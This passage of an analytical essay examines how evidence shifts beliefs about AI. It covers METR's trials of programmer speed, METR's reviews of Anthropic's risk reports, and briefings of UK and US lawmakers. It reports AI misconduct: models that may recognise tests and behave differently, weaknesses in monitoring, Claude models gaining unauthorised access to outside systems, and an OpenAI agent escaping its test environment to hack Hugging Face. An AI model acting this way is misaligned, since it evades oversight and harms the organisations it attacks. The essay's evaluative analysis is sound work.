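Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

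A few such omissions can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take an hour each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If she submits only the first nine, the experiment will show no effect. Across all ten, AI would reduce her total time from 29 hours to 11.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR therefore decided to change the design. Its options include running shorter experiments with higher pay, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and assigning each programmer to use AI for every task or none. The last option would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even more might refuse to join.

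Other measurements from 2026 suggest larger gains, but they don't include a comparison with work done without AI. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with an AI coding agent, and estimated that tasks with AI went 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats this as a rough upper limit, because people also use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. The research group Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each change to the code of OpenAI's programming agent Codex. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, one person's output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. Both results depend on estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, which the programmers in the first trial misjudged.

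The 19% slowdown was measured in particular people using the tools of early 2025. It is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge their own speed, but not that AI slows programmers down today.

### Why beliefs about speed matter for risk

If AI makes AI researchers much faster, more dangerous systems may arrive before governments and companies are prepared for them. Companies often ask their staff how much AI speeds them up, and forecasters use the answers. In the first trial, the programmers believed their tasks took 20% less time, which would imply 1.25 times as much output per hour, but the measured result implies 0.84 times as much.

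Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up programming would not show how much it speeds up research as a whole. Suppose programming takes up half of a project and AI makes it three times as fast. The project then takes two-thirds as long, so it goes only 1.5 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR allowed for such differences in its November 2026 review of Anthropic, and treated staff polls that suggested gains of up to 12 times as very weak evidence compared with a measured acceleration of about two times.

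Counting code instead of asking people creates other problems. Anthropic said its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line was as good and as concise as before, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the note. In the first METR trial, programmers wrote 47% more code with AI for tasks of similar expected length, but took longer. The difference in code could be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that lines of code are a stable measure.

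A company that overestimates how much AI speeds up programming may rush out safeguards it doesn't need yet, while one that still relies on the slowdown measured in 2025 may prepare too late.

### Did the programmers change their minds?

Nobody seems to have studied whether the trial corrected the 16 programmers' error about their speed. They gave their 20% estimate in an exit survey, and Becker and colleagues don't report asking them again once the results were known. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, but this is weak evidence of what they believed, since they may have found work more pleasant with it.

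METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, which matters more for research progress, ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected their estimates. They may also have overcorrected, or had work that AI helps less with.

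Some of the other workers probably did exaggerate. Seven reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could look at the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

The clearest case of someone changing their mind is a programmer who wasn't in the trial. In *Where's the Shovelware?*, Judge (2025) recalls that a week before he read METR's results, he told someone AI made him about 25% faster. He then tested himself by estimating how long each task would take without AI, flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recording how long he took. Kling's *AI and Software Productivity* quotes his report that after six weeks he still couldn't tell whether AI made him faster or slower, and that he would have needed another four months of data to find out. Judge went from a confident belief to justified uncertainty, but he is one person,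 and people who read the study and carried on as before had less reason to write about it.

His difficulty would apply to most personal feedback of this kind. The 16 programmers completed about 15 tasks each. Each programmer supplied about a sixteenth of the data, so the margin of error for one person is roughly four times as wide on the logarithmic scale. An average programmer's own result could therefore range from 36% less time with AI to more than twice as much. The group's result is more reliable, but any one programmer can reply that she is an exception. She might be right, since the researchers estimated that AI slowed down only three quarters of the group.

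### Readings compared with measured feedback

Only Field measured beliefs before and after people received new information, so the two studies don't show that feedback changes more minds than reading does. But the programming trial could show which beliefs were wrong. If a programmer now lowers her estimate of how much AI helped her in early 2025, we have good reason to think she has become more accurate. We don't know whether the same is true of one of Field's experts who becomes more worried after reading Russell.

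An experiment could test whether feedback helps programmers forecast their own speed more accurately. Researchers would time a group of programmers with current tools, show half of them the results, and ask everyone to forecast their speed on a new set of tasks. They would then time those tasks and compare the accuracy of the two groups' forecasts.

The same method would work for some of the questions that divide AI experts. Field's statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI is too broad to test, but researchers can test whether a particular model interferes with attempts to shut it down. Experts could write down how often they expect this to happen and then compare their predictions with the result. They might still disagree about future systems, but those who were wrong about this model could use the result to correct their beliefs about it.

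## Outside review of a developer's claims about its own models

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their newest models and have reasons to prefer some conclusions over others. Anthropic has published assessments of its own models' risks since 2025, and METR, which ran the programmer trial, has reviewed several of them. METR has repeatedly agreed that the risk was low, but often for different reasons. In November 2026 it also found that Anthropic had understated how much its research was speeding up.

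### What Anthropic claimed

Some of the claims concern misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's rating from "very low" to "low".

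Anthropic based its argument for "low" on several claims. It said that its models were probably not hiding strong abilities, and that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It also said that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain situations. It was less sure that they would work against a model with hidden misalignment in everything it did, and called success only "somewhat likely".

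These layers can fail together. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledged models may recognise tests more often than researchers think and behave differently in them. A model that did so could hide both its abilities and its aims, so the layers are not independent evidence of safety.

The August report also covered the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that AI was making that research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Doubling matters because Anthropic had set itself a threshold for this speedup. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its models much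 harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its own AI development.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on misalignment in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

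The reason for a low risk rating affects how long the rating will hold. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model is misaligned, that it is capable enough to cause one, and that safeguards fail. One person puts the chances of these at 10%, 1% and 50%. A second person puts them at 0.1%, 100% and 50%. Both get a risk of 0.05%. If the next model has a 20% chance of being capable enough, the first person's estimate rises to 1%, while the second person's stays at 0.05%. Jurkovic and colleagues reasoned more like the first person, so their agreement with Anthropic about models from July is little evidence about the risk from later ones.

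METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different danger, that AI might automate research and so lead to a catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Part of that evidence was a small survey of staff about how they used the model, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer such questions badly. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

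In the same review, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but anyone with the survey data could confirm it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's next review was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Its estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled applied to well-specified tasks.

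The public part of the evidence is a combined score from many tests, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR got only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic had progressed rather slowly before late 2025, so some of its later speed may have been catching up.

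The philosopher Toby Ord reached 1.4 by a different argument. According to Rodriguez, Ord argued that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump makes the remaining trend less steep. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. This may well be true, but it means readers have to accept the estimate because of evidence they can't see.

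METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its former level. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could therefore depend on whether the threshold applies to all of the acceleration or only AI's share.

Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. The findings did depend on redacted material, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

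Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied the same day in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both points are reasonable. One compromise would be to let a second group of outsiders see the full version and say whether they agree.

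### What the public version left out

METR also compared the public August report with the private one. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

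In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. METR also concluded that, overall, the public report understated the acceleration.

The public claim may have been true, since nobody has measured the July speed-up well enough to tell whether it was, for example, 1.6 or 2.4. But someone who read "less than a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3, when the company's own best guess was nearly 2. The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters here because it could decide whether Anthropic owed the public stronger security.

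### Did the review change Anthropic's position?

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Under its policy, an expected speed-up is enough to meet the threshold. So Anthropic moved towards METR's view of where the company stood in the autumn, but did not concede that the July models had met the threshold. Rodriguez adds that the filing contained no plan, only a statement that the company was evaluating the implications.

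The review did not necessarily change Anthropic's mind, although METR had questioned this exact claim and the company revised it within a week. Anthropic had written in August that it might already be past a factor of 2, so its private belief did not have to change much. Its evidence was also changing independently of METR. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, that share rose from below 1% in February to 26% by August. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company also finished training two more internal models between August and October, too late for the August report to cover them.

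Anthropic had other reasons to make a statement. A company about to sell shares has to tell investors about important risks, and McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood relative to its policy. He said Anthropic had invited METR because the company expected progress to keep accelerating.

The review probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying "less than 2", but there is only weak evidence that it changed what people at the company believed. Dated internal estimates from before and after Anthropic's researchers saw METR's analysis would be a better test. Even those might be hard to interpret, because the two teams talked throughout the 11 weeks and could have exchanged ideas long before there was a draft.

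In a much clearer case, outside review changed what Anthropic knew about incidents during cybersecurity tests. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Before METR had reviewed anything, preparing the files for it had corrected the false belief that there had been only three incidents.

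### What makes a reviewer independent

The terms of METR's two autumn reviews differed in ways that affect how much a reader can learn from them.

| | October, misalignment | November, acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What METR used | The internal version of Anthropic's report | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's rights before publication | To veto the review or redact any part of it | To redact non-public information |
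| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence |

A reviewer with more access learns more of the company's secrets, so the company has more to remove from the review. The October review's terms were less independent on paper, but readers got the full review.

A company's right to veto publication can still make published reviews misleading. Suppose a reviewer gives a favourable verdict 80% of the time when a risk is low and 20% of the time when it is high. A favourable verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a company secretly commissions three such reviewers, who work independently, and publishes only one favourable verdict, it will have one to publish 99% of the time when the risk is low and 49% of the time when it is high. The ratio then falls to about 2. Anthropic allowed a critical review to appear in October, which counts against the suspicion that it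 selects reviews this way. Announcing reviews before they begin would remove most of the problem, since people would notice if one never appeared.

Whoever picks the questions can also limit what a review finds. In October, METR judged an argument that Anthropic had constructed, and a reviewer working through a company's list of dangers may overlook one that isn't on it. In November, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, though Anthropic withheld some information and the interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself.

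Almost all of METR's evidence therefore came from Anthropic. A mistake in the company's data would mislead both METR and McCandlish, so his agreement with METR doesn't count as a second independent report. An economist, Karthik Tadepalli, supplied better support by checking part of the result against public data. Rodriguez says he had expected to cast doubt on it and came away convinced. METR sometimes produces its own evidence. It says that in March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

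Money seems to be a smaller problem. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR had also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could offend Anthropic without running short of money. But a reviewer still needs the company to grant access to its data, and may soften its criticism to be invited back. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic granted METR its deepest access three months after METR had called the company's evidence inadequate.

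Personal ties can have a similar effect. A reviewer may be lenient with former colleagues or a possible future employer, and even a good working relationship creates some dependence. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected and analysed data and commented on METR's work. Mowshowitz quotes METR's view that the two probably knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. That made them the obvious people to ask, but METR may also have missed the same problems they did.

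### Whose beliefs an organisation publishes

Most of the METR staff on the project thought progress had doubled, but the team disagreed about much of the evidence, so writing that "METR thinks" this would overstate their agreement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic's threshold appeared to have been crossed already, while METR's official review called this plausible. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

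An organisation can adopt a position that most of its members reject. Suppose three colleagues must decide whether their company has crossed a threshold, which requires both that progress has doubled and that AI is the main cause.

| | Has progress doubled? | Is AI the main cause? | Has the company crossed the line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
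| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three vote on each condition and combine the results, the company announces that it has crossed the line, but if they vote directly on the conclusion, it announces that it has not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Changing the voting procedure can change the company's position even if none of the three changes their mind.

Lawyers, commercial secrecy and the wish for a single clear message can also make a company's published position differ from what its staff believe. Anthropic's two August reports differed from each other. Whether a published position changes is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone has learned anything.

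Reviewers could show how much team members disagree by publishing each member's estimate, as some forecasting studies do. "Most of us think about 2" could describe a team whose estimates are all between 1.8 and 2.2, or one in which a large minority estimate 1.3.

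## Lawmakers who received briefings, research and public warnings

Lawmakers' public positions can differ from their private beliefs. Campaigners and researchers have told lawmakers about AI by email, in face-to-face briefings and through public warnings, but have mostly recorded what the lawmakers did next, such as clicking a link, signing a statement or calling for a new law. Experiments on other subjects have measured lawmakers' factual beliefs directly, and most found that good evidence made those beliefs more accurate.

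### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, two researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) compared three kinds of email. One told a story about AI, one gave expert information, and a control email only described the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Each office received one of the six emails at random, and all six invited the office to a webinar.

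The researchers then counted who clicked the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story.

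The ethical and economic versions did about equally well. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more, and so did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff point out that this creates a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most.

The same article describes the stories as at least as "persuasive" as expert information, but clicks and sign-ups measure attention, not belief. A legislator who reads about a wrongful arrest may believe the story, doubt it or look for a reply to it, and the person who clicked may have been an assistant. Stories can also reduce legislators' support for a policy, as Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues found for early childcare in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*.

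### Correcting lawmakers' factual beliefs

*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), by Adam Zelizer, Patricia Kirkland and Elizabeth Dorssom, comes closer to measuring corrections. It examined what legislators believed about how proposed policies would affect public finances, and how those beliefs changed after the legislators received expert research. The beliefs were inaccurate and biased at first, and the research made them more accurate. Legislators knew and learned about as much as members of the public who did the same tasks.

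By the time legislators voted on bills, however, they seemed to rely on accurate beliefs. The researchers credit the way legislatures work rather than any special expertise or reasoning skill among the members. This is a reason not to judge a legislature by its members' first reactions to news about AI, since hearings and expert staff may correct some mistakes before a vote. But it is easier to correct a mistake about the cost of a scholarship than one about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

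Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, found that state and local officials in the United States moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards expert evidence whether or not it suited their party. In a national survey, Lee gave the officials established expert findings on three policy debates, some more welcome to Democrats and others to Republicans. The result held both when Lee compared different officials and when Lee compared the same officials' answers over time.

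Lee chose questions on which experts had established findings. Experts have no such finding on the chance of extinction from AI, so the result applies better to narrower questions, such as whether a particular model can help an amateur break into a network.

In two experiments reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 sitting US legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, based on a large 2016 survey. Despite extensive efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who opened it were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions. Kalla and Porter conclude that elected officials may resist factual information.

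Most of the legislators never saw the information, however, so they can't have rejected it. They may have been too busy, or may have thought they already knew their voters. It is more worrying that those who did look didn't improve, but there were few of them. Even if all 2,346 legislators had been in the first experiment, 11% would be only about 258 people, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement.

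Legislators did learn about public opinion in a survey experiment described in *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators' Support for Undemocratic Practices* (2023). State legislators greatly overestimated how many of the other party's voters held undemocratic views, and their estimates improved when the researchers gave them accurate figures. They got the figures in the survey itself, so they didn't have to open a dashboard. They may also have been less sure of their knowledge of the other party's voters than of their own constituents.

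Even a successful correction may not change what a politician wants to do. Thal (2023) surveyed 1,265 candidates for state legislatures and found that they tended to overestimate how many people were struggling financially, the opposite of what Thal had expected. Thal then corrected the mistakes of a randomly chosen group, and the results suggest that politicians' preferences on the policies studied would be much the same if they had the facts right.

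### What ControlAI told UK parliamentarians

The largest effort to brief UK lawmakers on extinction risk for which detailed figures are available is by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who leads the group's work with the UK's legislatures, counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only their staff attended the other 14. About 42% of the briefings were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for members of the House of Lords and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

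Few of the lawmakers knew much about AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) estimates that 80% to 85% of the first group were only somewhat familiar with it, often from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staff member thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good.

A briefing lasted about 45 minutes. The ControlAI advisers explained that developers don't program an AI system's abilities line by line, but train it on large amounts of data and don't fully understand the result. They also used several kinds of supporting material:

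| Material | What it is evidence for |
| --- | --- |
| A 2023 statement by AI scientists and company heads that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | Many people who know AI well take the risk seriously |
| Research by Apollo Research on AI models that scheme | Some models can deceive people in tests |
| A YouGov poll in which 87% wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release | Voters would support regulation |
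| Safety rules for bridges, medicines and aircraft | Other risky industries have to show that their products are safe |

None of this is direct evidence of how likely extinction is. The poll gives a politician a good reason to support regulation, but it would do so even if the public were wrong about AI.

The sources also overlap. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement and led the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which García Martínez recommends citing. García Martínez also recommends quoting a speech by the UK minister Peter Kyle that drew on the report, and often mentions an article in *The Times* about the Apollo research. The speech shows that a minister takes the problem seriously, but someone who treated it as separate evidence of the danger would be counting the same evidence twice, like the participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment.

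Some of the briefings probably corrected false beliefs. García Martínez recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. Anyone who had assumed that such behaviour must be deliberately programmed gained a more accurate understanding of how AI works. Another parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop an unacceptably dangerous system. García Martínez suggests asking in reply whether boards always prevent harm, but the post doesn't report whether the parliamentarian's view changed.

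The message was also one-sided, as in some studies of the public. The advisers answered objections, such as the claim that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. They pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees had given up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. But ControlAI chose which objections to answer, and García Martínez doesn't describe inviting anyone who thought the risk was small.

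Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms also often lobby them about AI's benefits. This makes their information more varied overall, but not necessarily about extinction. A company that explains how AI could shorten hospital waiting lists gives no evidence about whether superintelligence would be safe. To judge that, a lawmaker would need to hear from someone who had studied the same arguments as ControlAI and disagreed.

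### How many signed, and what they signed

ControlAI asked the people it met to support a public statement. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers it had briefed had done so. By 5 May 2026, its campaign had 125 supporters, about 9% of all UK parliamentarians, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza of Torchbearer Community. The post reports a success rate of about 48.5% among those who hadn't supported the campaign before their meeting. It also discloses that Torchbearer Community works with ControlAI, that some ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community, and that ControlAI could comment on a draft.

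The two rates suggest that later lawmakers signed more readily, or that some of the early ones signed after taking time to think. García Martínez reports that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began spreading through introductions from colleagues. Meetings don't seem to explain all the signatures. The post attributes the 125 supporters to more than 160 meetings, but 48.5% of 160 is only about 78, so many of the others may have signed by email or before a meeting started.

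We can't tell from the 48.5% success rate how many lawmakers the briefings persuaded, because lawmakers chose whether to attend. Suppose ControlAI invites 1,000 lawmakers, of whom 100 already agree with the statement but haven't seen it. If 80 of those 100 and 80 of the other 900 accept a briefing, half of the lawmakers briefed will sign even if the briefing persuades nobody. The real invitations may not have worked like this, but the success rate doesn't rule it out.

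A signature is also hard to translate into a belief about extinction. The statement has three parts:

1. Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
2. Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security.
3. The UK should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

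The first part is true, and a person can accept it while thinking the experts are wrong. A supporter of the government might sign mainly because the third part repeats a promise the government had already made. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could sign because the burden of regulation seems small compared with the possible loss, while someone who puts it at 20% could refuse because she expects this kind of regulation to fail.

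García Martínez has a sensible reason for counting signatures anyway. Parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a briefing was a waste of time, so signing a statement is better evidence of their views than a compliment. Supporting a statement about extinction can also be politically risky, and staff and MPs had predicted that nobody would do it. This reasoning applies best to the earliest supporters, because signing was less risky once dozens of colleagues had done it, which made a new signature weaker evidence of conviction.

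The Effective Altruism Forum post also compares ControlAI's speed with that of eight other UK campaigns. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, or about 94 a year. A campaign for a referendum on the European Union grew at a similar rate, winning the backing of 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI's pace is impressive for a group that started without contacts in Parliament. But a campaign can recruit politicians quickly whether or not its factual claims are right. The other campaigns include one for stronger climate laws and a group of MPs who opposed net-zero policies, and both found dozens of supporters.

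### What a comparison group would add

Other factors could also have led lawmakers to sign. García Martínez mentions growing concern about sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development, as well as emails from constituents. ControlAI had no comparison group of unbriefed lawmakers from the same period, so it can't separate the effects of these factors from the effects of its briefings.

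An experiment in an unnamed southern US state shows how much difference briefings can make. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes one-to-one briefings for 76 state legislators on bills about military veterans. Zelizer, an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans, prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random. He handed out one-page reports and talked for about 15 minutes, as he explains in Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. All 76 legislators accepted, so the results don't depend on who was willing to attend.

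Zelizer then checked which bills the legislators cosponsored, meaning that they publicly added their names in support. Each combination of one legislator and one bill counts once:

| | Combinations | Cosponsored | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislator not briefed on the bill | 912 | 74 | 8.1% |
| Legislator briefed on the bill | 304 | 41 | 13.5% |

At the 8.1% rate in the first row, about 25 of the 41 cosponsorships would have happened without the briefings, so the briefings added about 16.

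Zelizer's briefings on one bill pointed out flaws in its drafting, and the legislators he briefed on it were less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it. They seem to have responded to what he told them, not just to the friendly attention. A campaign that always argues for the same conclusion can't run this check.

In 2016, Zelizer went back to test whether the effect spread between legislators who shared an office in pairs. For every five who supported a bill because of a briefing, about three more did so because of their officemate. This fits García Martínez's account of support spreading from one parliamentarian to another. Following a well-informed colleague can be reasonable, but signatures gained that way add little independent evidence.

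Veterans' bills are popular and attract little controversy, and Zelizer warns that the effects might be smaller on more prominent issues. ControlAI could measure its own effect by listing the parliamentarians it hasn't approached and inviting a randomly chosen half to a briefing. Six months later, it would compare signatures across the two halves, keeping those who declined in the invited half. It could also ask both halves a few factual questions about AI to find out whether the briefings corrected any beliefs.

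### An AI attack in July and a resignation in September

US lawmakers' interest in AI risk rose suddenly in September 2026. Two months earlier, according to Reuters, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that hundreds of agents coordinated and used the internet to break into the company's systems.

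The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares. On 8 September, Coxon warned on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that several current employees agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Another, Samuel Marks, thought extinction could happen in the next few years.

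Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal regulator, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and asked for answers by 1 October. Republican leaders in the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent.

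President Trump had supported "kill switches", which let people shut down an AI system, and other AI safety measures. He had also warned that burdensome rules could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. He took both positions before Coxon's post, so they aren't evidence that Coxon's warning changed his mind. Senator Ted Cruz and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with campaign groups. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

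### Did the warnings change what members of Congress believed?

The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can escape a test and attack a real company, so a lawmaker who had thought otherwise should have dropped that belief in July. The attack is weaker evidence about extinction, because it shows that safeguards can fail but not that AI could defeat every attempt to stop it.

Some lawmakers had responded to the attack before Coxon spoke. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill to require kill switches. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Lieu's office, connects the bill with the OpenAI incident. Several lawmakers had also sent OpenAI questions. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, told Reuters in late July that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while". So Coxon's warning didn't cause all of the activity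 that newspapers reported in September. But the attack can't easily explain the timing either, because the much larger reaction came two months later.

Coxon's main claim, about what AI developers believe, should not have surprised anyone who knew that the heads of leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement. But lawmakers who had dismissed that statement as marketing had reason to reconsider, because someone who gives up shares to issue a warning probably means it. Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon, which makes it less likely that Coxon was unusual.

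A sincere person can still be wrong. Some employees of a large AI company will probably think the technology could kill everyone, and one may resign over it, whether the true risk is high or low. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon had worked at the same company and probably knew much of the same evidence, so they don't count as three independent sources. A lawmaker who learned from them that some developers fear extinction corrected a belief about developers. How far this should change her view of the risk depends on how well she thinks developers can judge it.

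Few members of Congress had heard the case for extinction risk in person. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the newspaper that this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, only 18 of them were members, about 3% of Congress. The briefings may have made some of those 18 more receptive in September, but it would be hard to tell, because members who agreed to a briefing may already have been more interested.

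Public attention probably explains some of the reaction. Reuters describes a broader response than earlier warnings by AI company staff received, and Coxon's post had spread rapidly online. Politicians have a reason to comment on a subject voters are talking about, even if their own opinions haven't changed. Lieu, for example, had signed a statement about extinction from AI in 2023, so his call for action in September 2026 didn't reflect a new belief.

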